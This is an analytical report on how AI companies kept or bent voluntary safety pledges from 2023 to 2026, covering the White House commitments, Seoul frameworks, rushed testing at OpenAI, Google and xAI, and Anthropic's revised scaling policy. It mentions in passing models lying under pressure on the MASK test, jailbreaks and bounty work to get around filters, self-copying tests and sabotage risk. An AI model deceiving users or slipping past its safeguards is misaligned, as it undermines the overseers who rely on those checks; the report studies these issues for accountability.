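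The top row overstates the companies' performance. Eight of the 16 made no audio or image models, and Wang and colleagues generally gave them the points for marking content because they had nothing to mark. Those four points are 13 percent of the total, as much as Apple's entire score. The eight companies that made such models still averaged 84 percent, many of them by following a shared industry standard for labeling content.

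One indicator shows how the scoring worked. The second commitment includes sharing information with governments "regarding trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to circumvent safeguards". Wang and colleagues counted only information that was not already public. All 16 companies belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, and each got a point under a different indicator for joining a forum. But the researchers found no evidence that companies gave the government private information through the consortium, so membership did not earn this point. Neither did testifying to Congress, selling AI to agencies or answering investigators. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point, because each had signed a memorandum giving the institute direct access to its models for risk assessment. It added a little over three percentage points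 to each of their totals.

Even with this careful decision, a memorandum that permits access does not show what the institute tested, how long it had, or whether the company changed anything as a result. And a company that had privately briefed officials about a dangerous capability would have scored zero.

### Disclosure, conduct and the Frontier Model Forum

The scores measure what companies disclose, which is only indirect evidence of what they do. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that only the commitment to publish reports requires a company to make anything public. A company that scored zero for protecting model weights may have poor security or may have disclosed nothing about it. They still thought companies disclosed too little about weight security, because at least one company had met each of the three indicators on weights, apparently without harm.

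A zero for bug bounties is more damaging than a zero for protecting model weights. A company can protect its weights without telling anyone, but a bounty has to be public so that people know to report problems. Eight companies scored zero for bounties, most likely because they had no qualifying scheme.

High scores should also be read with care, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did something that worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organizations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the pledge, had found several cases of minimal compliance. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked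 the companies, told the newsletter that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. The programs at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. He thought even such a program "arguably complies with the commitment" because the wording was so vague. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI and Microsoft full marks for third-party reporting, and Google and Meta half marks. OpenAI may have widened its program by the end of 2024, or the researchers may have applied an easier test.

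Stein-Perlman also found no sign that Microsoft or Meta tested whether their models could copy themselves, a danger named in the White House text. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be considered a precursor to self-copying. This is a narrow reading of the promise, but a defensible one if a model that cannot hack probably cannot copy itself.

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent in the study, compared with 45 percent for those that signed in September. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, took the top six places. These companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) averaged 74 percent, while the other ten averaged 41 percent.

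All six forum members were among the first seven signatories, so the two groups are nearly the same. The seventh signatory, Inflection, scored 37 percent, below the average for the September group. One company is weak evidence, but its score suggests that signing early did little by itself. Extra time is not a good explanation either, since the first seven and the September group both had more than 15 months before the cutoff.

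Forum membership earned companies a point on one indicator, for joining a forum that shares information about risks, but one point cannot explain a gap of more than 30 percentage points. The forum also publishes technical reports, partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments. A more important reason for the gap is probably that the White House wrote the pledge with frontier developers in mind. Wang and colleagues noted that better security for model weights makes little sense for a company that mostly does not develop models. They suspected that the first signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If they were right, a high score may largely reflect what a company would have done without any pledge, and the study could not separate that from the pledge's effect.

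### A week for GPT-4o

OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming based on documents from a period that included its launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, the *Washington Post* published a much less flattering account from some of the people who tested the model.

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which it had published in December 2023. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the new tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The testers finished in a single week, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

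A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the tests took a single week and agreed that the timing had been "squeezed", but said it was enough to complete them. The team had held dry runs beforehand and hired human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it had also agreed with the company's leaders that, if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process". She said it had done extensive internal and external testing to comply with the White House commitments and had held back some multimedia features for more safety work. She also said it would allow more time in future.

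Held defended the launch by citing the pledge, so OpenAI cannot argue that the pledge didn't cover GPT-4o. A week of testing with paid evaluators and a fallback model is more than token fulfilment, and the employees had expected the model to pass. But the fallback helps only if the tests are good enough to detect a problem, and OpenAI warned its internal advisory group that it would have little time to review the results. Because the White House set no minimum for testing, a company under pressure could keep shortening its tests without ever clearly breaking its word.

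The newspaper did not report that a particular rival had forced the date. The evidence about competition is stronger for the following year. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing eight OpenAI staff and outside testers, that they now had days for evaluations that had once taken months. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* gave the times as six months for GPT-4 and a few days for o3, a reasoning model. In a passage of the article quoted by the blogger Goldbach (2025), people close to the process attributed the change to "competitive pressures" from companies such as Meta, Google and xAI. One person testing o3 said OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less, and called the new pace "reckless".

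Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, disagreed, saying the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are", according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). He could be right even if the dates are accurate, because a company can automate tests that people used to do by hand, and o3's testers could build on work done for an earlier reasoning model, o1. But the testers complained of too few resources and less thorough tests as well as too little time. METR, an outside tester of o3, also said it had "relatively little time", less than it had spent on o1, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*.

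OpenAI's representative admitted that the GPT-4o schedule was too tight, and less than a year later several people described tight schedules again, despite Held's assurance. Most of the people who described tight schedules were anonymous, and the testers may have wanted more time than the risks justified. OpenAI's spokesperson responded to Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, by pointing to the newly updated Preparedness Framework, which the company can rewrite. A former employee told the newsletter, "I could never really tell what we had promised". If the staff did not know what the company had promised the White House, it would have been hard for them to object when it fell short.

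OpenAI also delayed its Astra model in August 2026 because hackers might use it to overwhelm human defenders, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. It had launched the model by September. The 2023 pledge did not require this delay, so the delay may be better evidence of what OpenAI does when it fears a particular misuse than of what the pledge achieved.

### After the change of administration

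The White House backed the pledge until January 2025. When the GPT-4o story appeared, Biden's spokeswoman, Robyn Patterson, said that he expected companies to meet their commitments. The pledge had no enforcement beyond this expectation. Wang and colleagues found that the White House had created no mechanism to monitor the companies or to tell the public what they had done.

After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop, a news site covering government technology, asked all 16 signatories whether they would stick to the pledge. Inflection, Scale AI and Nvidia clearly said yes or that nothing had changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent statements that did not answer the question. OpenAI said it was committed to working with the new administration and pointed to two of Altman's tweets, one about American leadership in AI. FedScoop printed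 no reply from the other seven. The three companies that reaffirmed the pledge all scored 50 percent or lower in the study, and none of the four highest scorers reaffirmed it to FedScoop, so a company's public support for the pledge was evidently a poor guide to how much it disclosed.

Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution expected companies to give safety less priority because federal pressure would ease, but Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought they would keep investing in most of the same areas. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order but did not cancel the commitments.

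In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed the commitments from its website. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that the company still intended to honor them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). In a study published that October, Wang and colleagues nevertheless described Anthropic as a model for others because a page on its website listed what it had done on each of its voluntary commitments.

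OpenAI has been less direct. Its *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), published in February shortly before a summit in Paris, opens by reaffirming the commitments made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but the opening does not mention the White House. OpenAI's safety page, in a copy kept by the tracking site ConductAtlas, acknowledges the White House pledge without renewing it, stating that the company "has made voluntary commitments to the US government", including on information sharing and cybersecurity.

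No government body is known to have tracked the commitments since, and no later study is known to have applied the 30 indicators to newer evidence. The nearest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's index, which grades safety practices in general. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the July 2026 edition, but only five companies completed the institute's survey. The index therefore also depends heavily on what companies choose to reveal.

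As of December 2026, none of the 16 companies is known to have renounced the pledge. Their 2023 promises last until regulations replace them. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that the accord Trump and several AI executives signed in September 2026 is also voluntary, so it did not end the pledge.

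## The Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul in 2024

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul that the British and South Korean governments co-hosted, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, to set limits on the risks it would accept, and not to develop or deploy a model that it could not keep within those limits. The White House signatories never made this last promise. The sixteen companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks.

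### The testing promise at Bletchley Park

Six months before Seoul, governments and AI companies had announced a different agreement, but nobody had written it down precisely and it soon ran into trouble. On 2 November 2023, at the end of the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met the main developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called the result a "historic agreement" to test models before and after release. Britain had just set up an AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) for this. The UK government wrote in its closing statement as chair of the summit that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing of the next generation of models".

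The UK government's record of the session itself, *Safety Testing* (2023), is much weaker. Participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating on tests. Governments acknowledged a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate the models developed in their countries. No company committed to giving anyone a model before release.

According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Politico reported in April 2024 that only one of the companies, London-based Google DeepMind, had given the British institute access to a model before launch. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not, and Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful public language model, without giving the institute time to test it. Anthropic's Jack Clark called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that Meta was an American company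 and should only have to follow American rules. People at other companies worried that testing could leak trade secrets and delay launches.

Readers of the newsletter then argued over whether the companies had promised anything. One suspected that the only commitment was the vague statement from the Bletchley session. Another thought Sunak's speech and the press release made a verbal agreement very likely, and pointed out that none of the companies had denied one when Politico asked. The newsletter's editors rewrote their opening paragraph to describe the evidence more carefully. The companies' silence suggests that they had agreed to something, but Meta's argument has some support in the session record, where governments mostly took responsibility for models developed in their own countries.

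### What the companies undertook in Seoul

The Seoul pledge is a written text with numbered paragraphs, so it is much clearer what the companies promised. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, reproduces it in full. The companies committed to three outcomes: managing severe risks, being accountable for doing so, and being open about how they do it.

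Most of the text is about managing risk. Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for its model to guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. It has to explain how it chose that limit and give specific examples of situations that would cross it. It must test for the ability before release and, where appropriate, during training. If a new model has the ability, the company follows a procedure it set in advance, such as adding filters that block such requests and testing again. It may continue developing and releasing the model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the limit. If no safeguard is good enough, it has committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

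The second outcome, accountability, is almost entirely internal. Each company promised to adhere to its commitments on risk, keep its governance under review, and assign staff and "sufficient resources" to the work. The companies agreed to no inspections or penalties, and neither host government took responsibility for checking compliance.

The companies promised to tell the public how they were carrying out these commitments, unless disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share the withheld details with trusted parties such as their home governments. They also promised to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing the risks of their models. A company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

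The companies also affirmed, in one long sentence, essentially the same eight practices as in the White House pledge. Seven of the 16 had not signed that pledge: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, and xAI. The Seoul pledge therefore added more to their commitments than to those of the other nine.

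The Seoul text has no exception letting a company exceed its thresholds because a rival has released something dangerous, although several companies later wrote such exceptions into their own frameworks. The text allows a company's approach to "evolve" if the company publishes its reasons. A company can therefore rewrite its framework without breaching the pledge, as long as the new version still contains thresholds and the promise to stop.

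### Who decides what is intolerable

Each company sets its own thresholds "with input from trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and the thresholds should align with relevant international agreements. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but the companies did not have to wait for the result before setting their own.

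The effect is easiest to see in biological weapons, where METR has collected the companies' definitions side by side:

- Anthropic's threshold was a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such weapons.
- OpenAI's was "meaningful" help to novices in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.
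- Google DeepMind's was help to people with low to medium resources that would add to the expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.
- Microsoft rated a model as high-risk if it gave a "meaningful uplift" to a moderately skilled person working on a known weapon, or to an expert working on a new one.
- Meta based its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

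These definitions could lead to different conclusions about the same model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare a new model with a world before today's chatbots, so they cannot excuse it by pointing out that last year's models were nearly as helpful. Under Meta's wording, help that people could already get elsewhere might not count. All five definitions depend on words such as "significantly" or "meaningful", and the company that wants to release the model decides whether they apply. Under the Seoul text, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but the companies did not agree on who would do this.

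A company also decides which of its models the pledge covers. The commitments apply only to frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". In the spring of 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report on the ground that it was "not a frontier model", because the company's own o3 and o4-mini did better on many tests (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). That is a natural reading of the definition, but it also means that a company whose best model trails the leaders can argue that it has no frontier models and so needs no framework.

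### Who published a framework

Four more companies signed just before the deadline, bringing the total to 20. The UK government's official page for the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records the addition on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named the four as the American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI.

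Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR. The table combines METR's list of signatories with its comparison of the twelve frameworks. The last three columns show whether METR found capability thresholds, conditions for halting a model's release, and conditions for halting its development in each framework.

| Company | Country | Framework | Thresholds | Halt release | Halt development |
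|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | UAE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | US | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | US | Draft, then full | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic | US | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | South Korea | Yes | No | Yes | No |
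| Nvidia | US | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Canada | Yes | No | No | No |
| IBM | US | Summary of existing practice | – | – | – |
| Samsung | South Korea | For AI on its devices only | – | – | – |
| Inflection | US | None | – | – | – |
| Mistral | France | None | – | – | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | None | – | – | – |
| Zhipu | China | None | – | – | – |
| MiniMax | China | None | – | – | – |
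| 01.AI | China | None | – | – | – |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed, so the pledge cannot have prompted those. Nine more had appeared by March 2025, when METR (2025) counted twelve, including a draft from xAI. The deadline probably helped, since so many companies published around it. No other company joined the list between March and December 2025. Apart from xAI, whose full framework was late, companies either published by roughly the date they had promised or did not publish at all.

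Publication of frameworks varied somewhat by region. Nine of the eleven American signatories published one, as did one of the two South Korean companies and one of the two from the Gulf. None of the three Chinese companies did, and neither did Mistral, the only signatory from the European Union. MiniMax and 01.AI joined only three days before the deadline, but they still had not published a framework ten months later. Zhipu had signed at the start. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) placed Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, well behind the three leading companies, in a group with xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, never signed the Seoul pledge.

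The Midas Project (2025) gave the harshest assessment, reporting in a press release of 19 February 2025 that ten of the original 16 signatories had not met every component of the pledge. The ten included Meta and xAI, although both had published something. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The group also found the thresholds vague in every framework, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

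METR's table records only whether a framework contains an element, so a "yes" can cover a strong commitment or a weak one. The Seoul text requires thresholds, conditions for halting release and conditions for halting development, but even by this lenient measure only six of the 20 signatories had all three. Cohere's framework had none of them. It concentrates on dangers such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination, whereas the pledge asks for a framework "focused on severe risks". Cohere therefore did not publish the document it had promised, although the harms its framework covers are real and may be the ones a maker of less powerful models is most likely to cause.

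METR's December 2025 list is the latest known full count of the signatories. Since then, the situation has changed mainly for the largest companies, which California law now requires to publish a framework. Any later count would be harder to interpret, because a framework updated to satisfy that law is not evidence of what a voluntary pledge can achieve.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the report on tests and risks that normally accompanies a new model. Google said the model led rivals on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Fortune (2025) judged that by omitting the report, Google had broken promises it made at the White House and in Seoul.

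Google explained that the release was "experimental". On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when the model went into full production. She said an experimental release was meant to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it. But as TIME pointed out, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users a few days earlier, saying it wanted to get its "most intelligent model into more people's hands asap".

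Google published the first model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It had only a brief section on safety, and Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, told Fortune that the information was "meager". A Google spokesperson said any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate" and promised a fuller technical report later. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests. Google concluded that the model showed "significant" improvements in areas including hacking, though not yet dangerous ones. It also mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

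In August, 60 British parliamentarians from more than ten parties signed an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The campaign group PauseAI organized the letter, and the signatories included Lord Browne, a former defense secretary. In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), they called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They wrote that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense", whatever its maker calls it. They asked Google to adopt that definition of deployment, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and disclose which governments and outside groups test each model and when.

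Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models go through "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK institute. It told TIME that outside testers had included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also disclosed that it had given the UK institute the model only after the March release. Google DeepMind had kept the Bletchley promise in 2024, when its American rivals had not, but a year later it did not keep it for its best model.

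In a background document, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the campaign group PauseAI accused Google of violating the "spirit" of its Seoul promise to assess risks before deployment, and of "explicitly" violating its promise to explain how governments and other outsiders are involved.

Google has a reasonable defense on risk assessment. It says it tested the model itself before release, and the Seoul text requires companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". The text also gives special weight to a company's home government, defined as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Google signed as an American company, so it could argue, much as Meta did in 2024, that the British institute was never entitled to test the model before release. The text sets no explicit deadline for publishing results, so a report that arrives three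 weeks late does not break one.

Google's defense is weaker on outside involvement. When Fortune asked whether the UK institute had tested the model, Google did not answer, and neither the public nor Parliament learned until late August that the institute had received access after the release. Google could say that the text requires only a general account of how it works with outsiders, not one for each model, but that would be a very narrow reading of a promise meant to let the public know who had checked. The "experimental" label was another narrow reading, like that of the hypothetical company that avoids a test by calling its new model an update.

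There is no direct evidence that a particular rival forced Google to hurry, but its rivals behaved similarly. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, according to Nolan. OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first card. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group had singled out Google because DeepMind was nearby.

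### xAI's draft

On 10 February 2025, the day of the deadline, xAI (2025) published an eight-page framework marked as a draft. It applied only to "future models not currently in development", so it covered nothing xAI was selling or building. Most of the thresholds were placeholders. The limit on the score of xAI's model, Grok, on a test of practical virology was "X%", with 15 percent as an example. According to the draft, expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on the test and the best existing language model scored 35.4 percent. If xAI had adopted its own example, it would have needed safeguards that cut a leading model's score by more than half.

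xAI said it would publish an updated version within three months, which set a new deadline of 10 May. It missed that deadline, as The Midas Project noticed and Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had not published a safety report on it by late August. The finished xAI *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is dated 20 August, more than three months after the company's own deadline and more than six months after the one it had accepted in Seoul.

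The August version has two real thresholds. Grok must answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. Limiting answers to restricted questions is sensible, because a model that knows dangerous things but reliably refuses to tell them is much less of a threat. The limit on lying is generous. xAI removed the example limits on six tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, but it kept most of the tests for measuring its models and wrote that it planned to add more thresholds.

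Elsewhere, xAI's final version was less firm than its draft. In February, xAI wrote that if it learned of an imminent catastrophe, it "would immediately notify" law enforcement and, if necessary, "would temporarily fully shut down" the system. In August, it wrote only that it "may" do these things. It also dropped a sentence saying that safeguards are adequate only if Grok's performance stays within the thresholds. In both versions, xAI allows that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risk that a particular test reveals. The Seoul text has no such exception, so a company that relied on one to release a model above its own threshold would break its commitment.

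Seven days after xAI published its MASK threshold as a condition for "system deployment", it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied in 71.9 percent of cases on MASK, according to Gallagher's article for The Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. This argument has some merit, since few programmers will press a coding assistant to lie about the kind of thing MASK asks, but the published threshold had no exemption for coding models. Gallagher also argued that the danger of losing control of an AI is, if anything, greater with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just inside the limit.

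xAI's conduct in 2025 included several of the forms of defection described earlier: token fulfilment in February, a missed deadline in May, and a narrow reading in August. It also had much less practice than its rivals at writing such documents. xAI (2025) replaced the framework again on 30 December with one that it said complied with California's new law. The latest known version, which xAI (2026) titled a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, took effect on 30 June 2026.

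### Whether a published framework keeps the promise

The companies committed "to develop and deploy their frontier AI models and systems responsibly", and to "demonstrate how they have achieved this by publishing a safety framework". Publishing a framework by the Paris summit met the deadline, but the commitments to follow it, be open about results and stop if necessary have no end date. A company that published a framework and then ignored it would have broken the pledge, although it would still be listed as compliant in any count based on publication.

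The Seoul commitments did not provide for anyone to check whether companies follow their frameworks, so most of what is known comes from small watchdog groups. Gallagher describes two disputed cases from February 2026, one of which involved Google. Google had promised in its framework to run new tests whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February it updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said the existing ones applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had done extra safety tests before launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher inferred that Deep Think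 had been running on the new model since the update, which would mean that people used that model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor.

The other case concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI classed as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that rating seemed to require safeguards to stop the model from acting against the company's wishes. OpenAI acknowledged deep in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet this standard. It argued that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the requirement was meant to apply only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the AI safety writer Steven Adler both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

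OpenAI may have meant the narrower rule and worded it badly. But it wrote the rule, tested the model, interpreted the wording and decided on the release. As Gallagher pointed out, no independent body could settle the disagreement before the model went on sale.

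## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its withdrawal in 2026

When critics said that Google, xAI and OpenAI had ignored their own safety frameworks, each company replied that the rule in question did not apply. Anthropic, by contrast, withdrew its best-known promise on 24 February 2026 and published its reasons. It had promised in September 2023 not to train or release more capable models until it had the safeguards they required.

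### Safety levels and the promise to pause

Anthropic made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any frontier developer. The policy required stricter safeguards as models gained more dangerous abilities. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, named after the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for systems that pose no serious risk, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for the chatbots of 2023. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon, or that showed early signs of being able to act on their own. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

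If a model halfway through training could already guide an amateur in making a biological weapon, and Anthropic's filters against such requests were unfinished, the policy would have required Anthropic to stop training and finish the filters. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary by Williams and Freund, quotes the company's description of this requirement as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

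The promise always had an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0, of October 2024, widened the exception considerably to cover any other developer that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and would press the US government to act. The promise had therefore depended on rivals' conduct for more than a year before Anthropic withdrew it, much as OpenAI's framework has since 2025. Many people still took the promise to be binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

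### Three revisions and one real test

Anthropic revised the policy three times before version 3.0. Version 2.0 kept the commitment to pause but loosened some of the related rules. Anthropic now had to repeat its full tests after every six months of improvements to a model, instead of every three. It also replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement that staff argue, from the best evidence available, that a model was still far from each threshold. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would now trigger more tests, but would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards.

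With the new version, Anthropic listed ways it had fallen short of the old one. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic prompting techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and one set was not designed to give the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in each case. It said it had lengthened the interval between tests because the shorter one had led its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. A company with no rivals could have given the same reason, so these changes look more like learning from experience than retreating under competition.

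Two changes in the spring of 2025 are harder to judge. In March Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. Its first ASL-3 model was two months away, and ASL-4 was still largely undefined. On 14 May it announced that ASL-3 security no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who sets out to steal a model. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that people seeking weapons were more likely to trick a chatbot into helping than to steal its weights, and that few employees could steal them anyway. That is plausible, but Anthropic had to meet the standard eight days later, and an outsider could not rule out that it wasn't ready.

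On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and switched on the ASL-3 protections as a precaution, because it could no longer show that the model was below the threshold for biological weapons. Since then, automatic filters have scanned users' requests and the model's answers and blocked dangerous biology and chemistry content. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around the filters and vets users who need an exemption. Its published plans for protecting the model's weights included requiring more than one person to approve access and planting fake weights as bait for intruders.

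This is the best evidence that the promise worked. Anthropic, judging its own policy, credits it with leading the company to build better filters, and reports that some other companies now have similar ones. It might have built filters anyway to avoid a scandal. But it did adopt a costly safeguard because of a doubt, as it had said it would. It also described the cost as reasonable, and a company can keep a pledge on those terms from self-interest alone. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would have done if the next level had meant losing its lead.

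### What version 3.0 changed

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its next threshold for AI research, the ability to fully automate the work of a junior researcher. It added that it was finding this ability increasingly difficult to rule out, and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to make a case that it had reduced the risk from a model with bad goals to an acceptable level. Two weeks after the report, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a higher one and turned the obligation to make such a case into a recommendation to the industry. Much of the work continued, because Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its best models.

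In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the central change is a table with two lists of safeguards. One contains what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do. The other contains what it thinks every frontier developer ought to do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. In outline:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
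| Helping people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or better ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams to make new weapons of this kind | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses; advise policymakers on early detection | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, which probably needs security against state-level theft |
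| Opportunities for an AI system to commit serious sabotage | Describe models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring in public reports | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating AI research, so that two years of progress take one | Attempt unusually ambitious security research; log and analyze all critical development work; test models' behavior systematically; get an outside review | Make a strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and the models themselves |

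The two lists differ widely in the lower rows. At the last threshold, Anthropic thinks developers should probably have security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves, but it promises only to do research towards that level of security. Anthropic reduced what it must do next, but Williams and Freund stress that it did not lower any safeguard it already had.

Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with dates. It calls these "not hard commitments but rather public goals" on which it will grade itself, and says it will strive not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot reach it. The goals have had some effect so far. Anthropic completed two by April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met another on 6 October, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons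 filters. The goal was to match everything that hundreds of outside bounty hunters could find. However, goals that a company chooses for itself are more likely to be within its reach.

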